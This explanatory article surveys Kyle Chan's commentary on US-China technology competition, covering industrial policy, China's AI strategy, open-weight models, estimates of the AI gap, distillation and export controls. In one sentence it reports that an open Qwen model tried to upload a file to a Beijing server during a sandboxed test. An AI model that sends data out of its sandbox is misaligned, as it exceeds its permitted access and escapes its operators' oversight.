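# Kyle Chan's podcast appearances and media commentary on US-China technology rivalry

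## Who Kyle Chan is, and his 2025 argument that China will dominate

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies how China builds up its high-technology industries. He joined the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, as a fellow in October 2025. Before that he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University and an adjunct researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation. In the Brookings interview *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he describes growing up in Los Angeles as the child of immigrants from Hong Kong, volunteering in Delhi, and later writing a doctoral dissertation on high-speed rail. He was interested in how China had learned to make the trains. It pushed foreign manufacturers into joint ventures with local firms, studied the technology they brought, and then designed its own trains. Chan began to see the same pattern in solar cells,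 telecoms equipment and semiconductors, and much of his public commentary since then builds on that observation.

Chan writes a newsletter, High Capacity, and hosts a podcast of the same name. His Brookings biography, *Kyle Chan*, lists testimony to the House Select Committee on China and articles in The New York Times, the Financial Times and Foreign Affairs. In 2025 he was a guest on CSIS's *China's AI Industrial Policy with Kyle Chan* and Manifold's *Kyle Chan on the Future of US-China Competition*, and in June 2026 he appeared on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has republished his writing. Kaiser Kuo also interviewed him on Sinica, a long-running podcast on Chinese affairs, and said that earlier guests had often recommended him (*Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows*, 2026).

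Chan's subject is industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, finance, procurement, rules and protection. His commentary on AI involves some further terms. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model, which Chan usually calls "open source", is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can.

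### The op-ed of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, The New York Times published Chan's *In the Future, China Will Be Dominant. The U.S. Will Be Irrelevant*, which interviewers still ask him about. A week earlier, Washington and Beijing had agreed to slash the tariffs they had recently imposed on each other. Chan (2025) argued that this truce hardly mattered. He wrote that a "Chinese century" might already have begun, and that historians might date it to the first months of Donald Trump's second term.

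Half of Chan's case is that the US is harming itself. Trump's tariffs put US companies' foreign markets and supply chains at risk. His administration was cutting public research money and squeezing universities, which led talented researchers to consider leaving, and it wanted to roll back support for clean energy and chipmaking. Chan also mocked Trump for saying Americans could get by with fewer dolls, as if China were just a maker of cheap toys. He argued that no tariff would persuade Beijing to drop a state-led approach that had served it so well.

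The other half of his argument lists China's strengths. China already led world production in twelve industries that he named, including steel, ships, batteries, drones and active pharmaceutical ingredients, and was forecast to have 45 percent of global manufacturing by 2030. In March 2025 Beijing had announced a $138 billion venture fund for fields such as quantum computing and robotics. China had installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined. The carmaker BYD had overtaken Tesla in global sales in 2024, although Tesla kept its lead in purely battery-powered cars until 2025. In March 2025 BYD was worth more than Ford, GM and Volkswagen combined. Chan treated DeepSeek, the start-up whose chatbot had startled Americans that January, as one of a series of "Sputnik moments", and in a later conversation with Grace Shao of AI Proem he called it only "the tip of the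 iceberg".

Most of these numbers measure output, such as tonnes, cars, robots or shares of production. They are good evidence that China can make things in enormous quantity, but weaker evidence about profit, productivity or living standards. Nearly every serious objection to the op-ed relies on that difference.

Chan did concede weaknesses, including the long property slump, the shrinking workforce and the ageing population. He answered that sceptics had been forecasting China's peak for years and had been wrong each time. That is a fair point about the sceptics, but it isn't much of an answer on demography, because demographic change is slow and its effects don't depend on how many earlier forecasts failed.

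The headline made a stronger claim than the text, which says that the Chinese century "may" have dawned. Nearly a year later, in Science Friday's *Is the US backing out of the electric vehicle market?* (2026), Chan told the host Ira Flatow that the headline "wasn't exactly my choosing, but the gist is captured there". He had meant the piece as a wake-up call.

Kuo had guessed this about the headline on the day the op-ed came out. In a friendly critique on Sinica, he agreed with Chan on tariffs, research and immigration, and said that if forced to bet, he would side with Chan that the spring of 2025 was the turning point. But he thought that describing an American century giving way to a Chinese one made China's rise look more coherent and inevitable than it is, and American decline more permanent. He also thought Washington's problem went beyond policy to a belief that US leadership is natural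 and right, which makes it hard to recognise a peer. Someone who was evidently Chan himself commented under Kuo's piece that he agreed with this and wished more of it had been in the op-ed.

Others rejected Chan's framing outright. Lowy Institute's *China as a future hegemon* lists what has drawn the world's talent to New York and California since the 1950s: deep financial markets, trusted courts, a willingness to grant residency and citizenship, the world's common language, and personal liberty. China has few of these. But the list also partly supports Chan's argument, since he accused Trump of damaging American openness and the country's research base.

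The Times columnist Ross Douthat has been the most persistent doubter. In *China's Quest to Engineer the Future*, an interview with the writer Dan Wang, Douthat (2025) called himself "pretty skeptical" of a Chinese century. He returned to the subject in *US-China power struggle*, around the time of Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing. There he revisited his 2020 forecast of a "Chinese decade", in which Chinese power peaks before the balance shifts back towards America, and admitted that one part of it had been plain wrong. His disagreement with Chan is partly about how long Chinese strength would last, since a Chinese decade and a Chinese century would look the same for at least the first few years.

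In August 2026, Evan Osnos made a similar case in a twelve-page New Yorker article. According to Axios (2026), he argued that America was retreating just as decades of Chinese state investment began to pay off.

### How one industry helps the next

Chan's more original claim is that the industries China leads support each other. Four months before the op-ed, he set out this idea in *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*, a newsletter essay of 22 January (Chan, 2025). He compares industrial policy to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece already on the table makes the remaining gaps easier to fill.

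He describes four channels. A new industry can buy parts from existing suppliers, who will adapt them to order. It can sell to existing domestic buyers, whom the government can push with tariffs or local-content rules if they prefer foreign goods. A country that can make inverters for solar farms can use the same know-how to make them for electric cars and railways. An input that several industries share gets made in larger volumes, which lowers its cost for all of them.

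Batteries are one example. Chinese firms first made lithium cells in bulk for laptops and phones. As a result, battery makers such as CATL and BYD had factories, trained staff and falling unit costs before electric cars were a serious market. Electric cars then needed far more cells, which further increased production and experience. Solar plants are also increasingly built with batteries. Chan calls this two-way growth between industries "industrial coevolution".

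When the smartphone maker Xiaomi moved into cars, it could get touchscreens and electronic controls from the phone industry's suppliers and batteries from BYD, a rival Chinese carmaker. According to TechNode's *BYD’s president Wang Chuanfu visits Xiaomi EV factory* (2025), the standard versions of Xiaomi's first two models run on BYD's iron-based "blade" battery, and BYD also assembles phones for Xiaomi. Each standard Xiaomi car sold may take a customer from BYD, but it also adds volume to BYD's battery lines. In an economy with many such ties, one firm's success can lower its rivals' costs.

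The essay shows convincingly that the links exist, but it doesn't estimate how much they matter. Chan's examples can't show how much of a Chinese car's low price comes from shared suppliers rather than from subsidies, wages or a price war.

Chan's accounts of who directs Chinese policy are also in some tension. In the op-ed, he credits a "state-dominated Chinese system" that can redirect resources at will. Yet in a June 2025 interview with The Wire China, he called the top-down view of Chinese policy one of the biggest misconceptions about it. Beijing signals what it wants, he said, and local governments find the money, court the companies and compete with each other. He made the two statements within weeks of each other, so he had not changed his mind. In the op-ed he was comparing Beijing with Washington, so he treated China's central and local governments as one state.

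Chan's later remarks keep to the messier version. In *China's technology long game*, a 2026 essay on five decades of planning documents, he argues that Chinese policy gets its results from persistence, not from "some hundred-year master plan". He pointed out to the Indian interviewer Pranav Manie that year, in *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics*, that several of today's champions began as outsiders. The carmakers Chery and Geely, for example, got around rules that reserved the industry for state firms. This partly answers a reader of Kuo's response who objected that DeepSeek came from private initiative rather than from a favoured state company.

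### Price wars and waste

If local governments all chase the same industries, they will build too many factories. Andrew Peaple, the editor who interviewed Chan for The Wire China, pressed him on this, on weak consumer demand and on jobs, and Chan conceded almost every point.

He agreed that China's tools raise production but do little to create buyers for it. He said local investment involved "a tremendous amount of waste" and a good deal of "amateur hour", as officials who knew nothing about data centres rolled them out. Companies expand hoping that a friendly local government will rescue them, and in solar, batteries, wind and electric cars they often end up with thin margins or none, which leaves little to spend on research. He called the problem "absolutely endemic". He added that Beijing has "a tin ear" for the worries of countries that receive its exports, and he expected more tariffs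 from Europe, Brazil and Indonesia. He said he had no easy answer on jobs, with China automating factories and driving while food couriers and taxi drivers grow anxious.

Chan later explained the incentives in more detail to Manie. Many Chinese firms try to maximise volume rather than profit, at least in the early years of an industry, and local officials win promotion by pointing to a new factory. The system rewards both, and nobody checks whether total output matches what people will buy. Beijing has campaigned against the resulting price wars, which Chinese commentators call "involution", but Chan said it had its foot "on the gas and the brake at the same time" because it called for investment in priority sectors while warning against over-investment. He thought the bias was still towards building.

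Chan does not accept that the waste refutes the strategy. Speaking to Peaple, he compared it to market bubbles, in which investors also pour money into companies with no profits. He told Brookings that China runs a portfolio and tolerates failures for the sake of the sector, whereas Americans were troubled for years by the bankruptcy of one subsidised solar company, Solyndra. The firms that survive China's brutal price wars are formidable competitors.

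Whether this holds depends on research spending. If thin margins leave the surviving companies too little money for new technology, the method undermines its own results, as Chan himself described in June 2025. BYD may show how a company can avoid this. Chan told Manie that BYD's business has suffered at home and that it is building plants abroad to make its profits there. Over the same period, he told Science Friday, it pioneered charging that fills a battery in about the time it takes to fill a gas tank. But BYD is only one company, and the strongest in the field, so its example is weak evidence about the others.

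Chatham House's *China’s tech advance means Western corporations must adapt to compete* (2025) quotes Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, warning that existing Chinese factories could supply the whole North American market and "put us all out of business". This overcapacity is a threat to competitors even if an economist in Beijing may count the idle production lines as waste.

Chan is more cautious about the outcome than his famous headline suggests. He wrote a newsletter piece arguing that Chinese electric cars would be strong but would not dominate, and he defended it to Manie. He said car buyers are loyal to brands and to their own countries' makers, and Chinese and foreign companies keep forming partnerships that blur the line between them. He expects BYD to do very well, but he doesn't expect Chinese firms to take 90 percent of the world market.

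### The "great reversal" and re-coupling

Chan turned next to those partnerships, and by February 2026 he had published an op-ed in the Financial Times on what he called the great reversal. For decades Western companies had brought know-how to China, as the train makers did. Now, in a growing number of cases, the Chinese firm is at or near the frontier and the Western one is there to learn. Georg Stieler, a consultant in Shanghai, had made a similar point on Chan's podcast, High Capacity, in December 2025, when he said that practical knowledge of robotics had begun to flow from China to the West. Asia Times gives further examples, including Porsche's new research hub in Shanghai and the fact that more than a third of the new molecules that Western drug companies licensed in a single year came from China.

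China once made foreign companies share technology in return for access to its market, and Chan concludes that other countries can now try the same with China. He told The Wire China that this was "a playbook worth exploring", provided that the factories actually bring jobs and supply chains with them. Canada has since begun to try it, offering lower tariffs on Chinese electric cars while asking for joint ventures and local production.

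Chan (2025) also argues, in his 19 December essay *US-China recoupling in an age of decoupling*, that the two economies keep forming new ties while their governments cut old ones. He starts from the gravity model of trade, which in its simplest form makes trade between two countries proportional to the product of their GDPs divided by the distance between them. The United States and China have the two largest economies, and container shipping has reduced the effective distance between them. Chan adds that as China grows more sophisticated, the two countries have more to exchange than cheap goods, such as research, licences and people.

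His best examples come from batteries and cars. Ford has licensed CATL's technology for cheap lithium iron phosphate batteries and will make the cells in the United States for low-cost electric cars and for storage at utilities and data centres. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, is building robotaxis on vehicles from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Many Chinese carmakers in turn depend on Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *Is China Cooking Waymo?* describes the same interdependence and argues that leverage is more evenly matched in self-driving cars than in frontier AI models.

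Kuo asked on Sinica whether political distance can overwhelm technological mass. The gravity model can't settle this, because it treats a tariff or a ban as added distance, and governments can add as much as they like. Distance has clearly prevailed in electric cars, since Chan says the 100 percent US tariff has effectively shut Chinese models out of the country. He suspects that Waymo wants Zeekr partly for markets outside the United States. Republican lawmakers have attacked the Ford deal, and Chan expects more such scrutiny, because every new tie is also a possible chokepoint. He still thinks the pull will strengthen as both countries push into the same technologies and progress in each country depends increasingly on progress in the other.

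America is far from irrelevant in Chan's December essay, where Chinese developers rely on American coding tools and Chinese AI companies want American chips. Chan has not presented the essay as a correction of the op-ed. The op-ed compared what the two governments were doing, while the essay looks at what companies do in spite of them. His policy views have, if anything, hardened. He supports export controls on advanced chips, partly because he doesn't want to regret not trying them, and he thinks they can slow China for a while. In the long run, he sees no substitute for American investment. He told Brookings that he used to be in the "run faster" camp and is now in the "run even faster" one.

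## His claim that the US and China are not running one AI race

In 2026 Chan argued that the US and China have different goals in AI. He said American labs want to reach AGI first, while Beijing cares much less about that race and wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan set out the argument on 9 March in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He repeated it to the House Select Committee on China on 16 April, to Ross Douthat in a New York Times interview on 14 May, and on the Brookings podcast The Beijing Brief on 23 June.

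When the podcast's host, Ryan Hass, asked whether "race" was the right word, Chan said no, because it "flattens everything". He told Brookings that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", internet slang for believing in AI but not in AGI. They think AI will transform the economy, as computers and the internet did, and they expect most of the gain to come from spreading it widely. Chan still wrote of "the AI race" a month later in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*.

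Chan gives his fullest evidence in his House testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He cites China's 2017 AI development plan and its more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He also notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud companies planned $650 billion for 2026. He told the committee that the US would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI.

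Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen reached a similar view in a working paper summarised by Harvard's HBS AI Institute. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and say the country has prioritised deploying AI across many sectors and stages of production.

Chan attributes the Chinese approach to Chinese companies' shortage of advanced chips and capital, and to Beijing's own priorities. He doesn't say how much each contributes, which matters because it may be hard to tell from China's behavior whether it can't move faster or doesn't want to.

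### Efficiency

The first of Chan's other races is to get more out of each chip. Chinese labs rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts. The model activates only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word), so it has the capacity of a very large network with much less computation.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them, or about 3 percent, for each token, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Its predecessor was the same size and used 95 billion for each token. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

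The chips still have to hold all 2.4 trillion parameters in memory, but low-precision number formats reduce the space the parameters need. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, so such a model would need about 4.8 terabytes. At 4 bits it would need 1.2 terabytes, but each parameter could take only 16 different values. Chan's example is Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI that uses a 4-bit format natively. He adds that some research has found very low precision makes models worse.

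Long texts also take a lot of computation. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" makes fewer comparisons, and Chan says other Chinese labs, including Z.ai, have adopted it.

American companies use many of the same methods, as Chan acknowledges, and are also moving to 4-bit formats. He says Chinese labs differ in putting efficiency at the centre of their research, largely because they have to. But a lab that wanted AGI and had too few chips would do the same, so this focus on efficiency is weak evidence of their goals.

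### Adoption, and whether the open models will last

The second race Chan describes is for users. Most leading American models are closed, so customers pay to use them on the developer's terms. Many Chinese labs instead publish open-weight models, along with detailed technical reports.

Chan told Congress that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers have also built more new models on Chinese models than on American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen family has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular starting point. Chan also cited Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast, capable and cheap. R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former White House official who joined Chan on the podcast, said American companies tell him privately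 that they are uncomfortable running Chinese models but do so anyway, at about 5 percent of the cost of American ones.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of adoption. A developer can download a model, try it once and delete it, and people who pay for closed models don't appear in Hugging Face's figures. Chan concedes that American companies earn far more from their models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise calls the long-term viability of the Chinese companies' business strategies uncertain. Trust is another obstacle to adoption. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

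Chan's adoption argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists several motives, including prestige abroad and undercutting American labs that charge for access. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the practice to Huawei's telecoms strategy, with free weights drawing customers to the paid services around them. These motives could weaken, because a company has less reason to give away a model that is good enough to sell, and a government has less reason to allow the release of one that could help an attacker.

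On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Beijing had been considering limits since at least July, when Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A month later, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, described an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

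The export rules that Beijing proposed on 16 October were milder than that might suggest. They cover 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exclude anything already public through open release, and Beijing promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The draft's outright bans are narrower. They include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

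Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had expected Chinese AI models to become closed since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet the open releases continued. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks openness brings the Communist Party too many political advantages for the party to abandon it, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

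In November 2026 two of the leading Chinese developers made different choices about releasing their models' weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later it was the top open-weight model on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights closed. PyTorchKR points out that Alibaba had opened a model in its top "Max" line only once before, in August, so the company was returning to its older practice, though Stan presents the decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to release smaller Qwen4 models.

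Fedasiuk's forecast therefore fits Alibaba so far but not Moonshot. Even if more companies follow Alibaba, Chan's argument could still hold, because a business that wants a cheap customer service agent doesn't need the most powerful model. His argument would be harder to defend if Beijing also restricted smaller models.

### Physical AI

The third race is to put AI into machines such as robots, self-driving cars and drones. In June, Hass asked which country was better placed to lead in AI innovation, and Chan divided his answer between "the virtual world and the physical world". In software, he said, Chinese labs could not match American spending on research, compute and experiments. American companies were also ahead in tools for AI agents and had business customers used to paying for software. In physical AI, he expected more and faster innovation in China.

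He gave two reasons. The first is that China has the world's largest supply chain for robot parts, including sensors, batteries, cameras, joints and hands. This repeats his older argument about overlapping industries, since many of these parts come from companies that also supply phones and electric cars. The second is that China has the most factories to put robots in. In 2024 it had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation, compared with 393,700 in the US, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

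Chan thinks the two advantages reinforce each other through data. Robots at work record what they see and do, and developers use the recordings to train better robots, which more factories then buy. He calls this a "data flywheel". It would be valuable because robot developers have no equivalent of the vast supply of internet text used to train language models.

The flywheel is the least proven part of his case. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement produces little that a humanoid robot could learn from, so the two million robots already in Chinese factories are a poor guide to how much useful data China has. There are still few humanoids. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO were still experimenting with them on their assembly lines when Chan testified. Local governments have also helped set up labs where human operators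 generate training data for robots, which suggests that ordinary factory work isn't yet producing enough.

The US lead extends beyond software. Chan told Congress that Waymo and Tesla were widely regarded as the world leaders in self-driving technology, and that Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence were developing some of the best AI models for robots. He doubts that American companies can manufacture at China's scale. In its summary of the June episode, Brookings wrote that China "leads" in physical AI innovation, but Chan had only said what he expected to happen.

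### Whether Beijing wants AGI

Much of this would also be true if China wanted AGI but didn't yet have the resources to pursue it. Chan gave two arguments against that reading in his interview with Douthat.

Chan's first example is the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's newest, that Washington was willing to let China buy. He argued that a country racing to build AGI would have accepted the offer. China's refusal is better evidence than a planning document, because turning down good chips holds back companies that are short of them.

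But Beijing had another reason to refuse, which Chan also mentions. It wants China to make its own chips, and every order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, says Beijing is trying to forgo American chips for this reason. A government that badly wanted AGI could still refuse the chips if it expected the contest to last many years, or feared that Washington would later cut off the supply. The refusal is good evidence that Beijing isn't in a hurry, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI.

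Chinese companies also got American compute through smuggling, and they could rent it in foreign data centres until the US moved to close that loophole in November 2026. Turning down H200s at home was not much of a sacrifice while companies could rent American chips abroad. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington stopped both the smuggling and the renting and withdrew its H200 licences, the American lead in compute in 2027 would double, from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve. That implies that these three channels would otherwise provide about half of China's supply.

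Chan's second argument is that a secret AGI project would be too big to hide. The figures in his testimony support this. American data centres now use hundreds of thousands of AI chips and as much power as a city. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned 500,000. Companies already short of chips would notice if a hidden project on the American scale took a large share of that output.

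This argument works well against a separate government programme, such as a Chinese Manhattan Project at a remote site, but less well against an AGI effort inside a company such as Alibaba, which already has large data centres and would only need to hide what some of its chips were used for. Chan's efficiency argument also weakens his case here, since the less compute Chinese labs need, the easier such a project would be to conceal.

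Some Chinese companies openly say they want to build AGI. Chan told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve it, and in his March essay he named DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general pattern. These exceptions matter because the two companies are among China's most important AI developers, and it would take only one lab to build AGI. Chan's claim is more convincing about Chinese policymakers than about the leading labs. He has often said that Beijing sets a direction and leaves much of the work to others, so we can't infer all of the companies' goals from its plans.

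Edelman questioned the idea of AGI itself, saying that nobody will be notified when it arrives and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If so, the American and Chinese goals are hard to distinguish. Beijing wants AI that can help to discover drugs, teach students and run government services. A system that could do all of that well would be close to AGI, even if Beijing didn't call it that.

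Edelman agreed with Chan that talk of a single race is too simple, and that American labs are "chasing the prize" while China chases applications. But he thought racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he saw a political and economic imperative behind it. In the US, it looked to him more like a justification for policies people already wanted.

China can be determined to catch up with the US in technology without believing that AGI is the end goal, so the contradiction is smaller than it first appears. Chan describes one such contest in his testimony, where he compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project.

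## How far behind he says Chinese AI is, before and after Kimi K3

Chan's argument about several races leaves open how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, which is the question Washington asks most often. He spoke about this gap at least five times in 2026, first in a remark to the South China Morning Post that *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes.

| Date | Occasion | What Chan said |
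|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Remark quoted by Abdullahi | He "wouldn't have guessed" a month or two earlier that Chinese companies would keep pace |
| 16 April 2026 | House testimony | Chinese models lag by "several months or more" |
| 14 May 2026 | Interview with Ross Douthat | The gap is three to nine months |
| 23 June 2026 | The Beijing Brief, with Hass and Edelman | There is "no way" Chinese labs will match American research spending and compute |
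| 30 July 2026 | The Beijing Brief, solo explainer | The gap is "much smaller than people had thought" and may be narrowing |

Chan said outright only in January that events had surprised him. His April and May figures agree with each other and fit an April estimate by the US government's AI testing centre, which put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

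Chan's June remark is about what labs spend. It doesn't conflict with his July remark, because a lab can stay close behind a rival that spends far more. In July he was reacting to a new model, and he attributed the surprise to "people" in general. His own estimate of the gap in May already went as low as three months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. The company said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

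Moonshot's own test results were more mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one score, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

Estimates of the gap then ranged from weeks to half a year. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the accepted figure of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He also told Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* gave a more sceptical estimate of at least four months and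 probably six. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, said five or six months in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, and he thought it had been nine to twelve months two months before.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. One common method is to count the months since the release of the American model that a Chinese model has just matched. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the tests that Moonshot chose, and beat Fable 5 on about a third, so the result depends on which of the two K3 is considered to have matched and which tests matter. The method also misses any American model that the public can't use yet.

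Timing also affects the gap, because a follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model. Chan recorded his explainer two weeks after K3 came out, when the gap was close to its smallest. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

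Chan also measures China's progress against Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June he told Brookings it would be bad for the United States if China got a Mythos-level model first and could test it on American defences. In July he said many people had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to reach that level, "but now that might be around the corner".

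This was a bolder claim than the one about the overall gap, and Chan gave less evidence for it. A high average score across coding, office work and web searches doesn't measure how well a model can break into a computer system. About a week before the explainer, Schneider said that Chinese models had not yet crossed the Mythos threshold.

Chan also said Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. He didn't name a test, and the saving depends on which models are compared. Flanders-China reports Artificial Analysis's average cost per task as $0.95 for K3, $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.06 for Sol, so K3 costs about a third as much as Fable 5 but only about a tenth less than Sol.

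### The word "race" returns

Chan rejected the word "race" on the same podcast. Five weeks later, he opened the Brookings explainer by describing a race between the US and China, which he called "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

The format probably explains much of this. In the explainer, Chan delivers a script of about six minutes alone, for people who may know nothing about the subject, and a race between two countries is a familiar way to begin. He had no interviewer to ask him about the word, as he had with Hass in June. Chan also moved quickly to his usual point that it matters who uses the models and how, and he never said he had changed his mind about the framing.

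He ended by saying that the race "isn't just America versus China anymore" and is now "open innovation versus closed control". The new framing is also too simple, since Alibaba's newest flagship is closed and Chan himself had told Congress in April that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia all release some open-weight models.

### Distillation and talent

American labs often attribute China's progress to distillation, in which a lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can replace expensive work. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the CFR podcast, gave the example of advanced physics, where a lab would otherwise pay people with doctorates to write problems and solve them step by step.

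Chan told Congress that Anthropic had reported large distillation campaigns by several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. He wants the government to help American labs coordinate against distillation, but he thinks it is hard to stop because the requests are difficult to tell apart from those of ordinary customers.

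Chan doesn't think distillation can explain everything, though. It gives a lab good training material, but the lab still has to design a huge model, train it successfully and make it cheap enough to run. A strong team can therefore get much more out of the same copied answers than a weak one. In his testimony, Chan said that distillation improves models only "to a limited extent", and after K3 he wrote that the model proved Chinese capabilities were real.

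Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, agreed that distillation could not explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI is one of the companies that complain about distillation.

Chan argues in the explainer that the gap between K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain. However, heavy distillation could help produce a narrow gap. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that followers gain more from distillation as the leading models improve. Schneider also said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and another US official, Michael Kratsios, had publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models.

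The tests on which K3 beat Sol or Fable 5 are better evidence for Chan, since it is hard to overtake a model just by copying it, though a lab could do so by copying different skills from different models and then adding its own training. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training K3 again without the copied material, which only Moonshot can do.

Chan inferred from K3 that "a lot of talent and a lot of resources" were going into Chinese AI. One release is weak evidence for that, but in April he had also cited the original methods in Chinese labs' papers, which American researchers recognise, and the large Chinese presence at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which he said reached as much as half in 2022. The papers are better evidence, because a count of Chinese researchers may include people who work in the United States. Other Chinese labs also released strong models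 that summer, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July.

The evidence is therefore good for talent but weaker for resources. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

### Money, chips and export controls

Chan has given slightly different reasons for the limits on Chinese labs. In January he said that for the start-ups "it was just a matter of getting access to capital", but in April he named both capital and chips. The two are related, since a company with enough money can rent chips abroad that it can't buy at home.

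In his testimony, Chan cited Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years and the four big American cloud companies' plans to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while the American companies average more than $160 billion each, about nine times as much. In June he cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

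Chan says export controls work in the near term because they limit Chinese labs' compute, which makes it harder for them to train large models and keep up with the frontier. Over a longer period, he says, the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and he told Brookings that China now wants to build the fishing rod instead of buying the fish.

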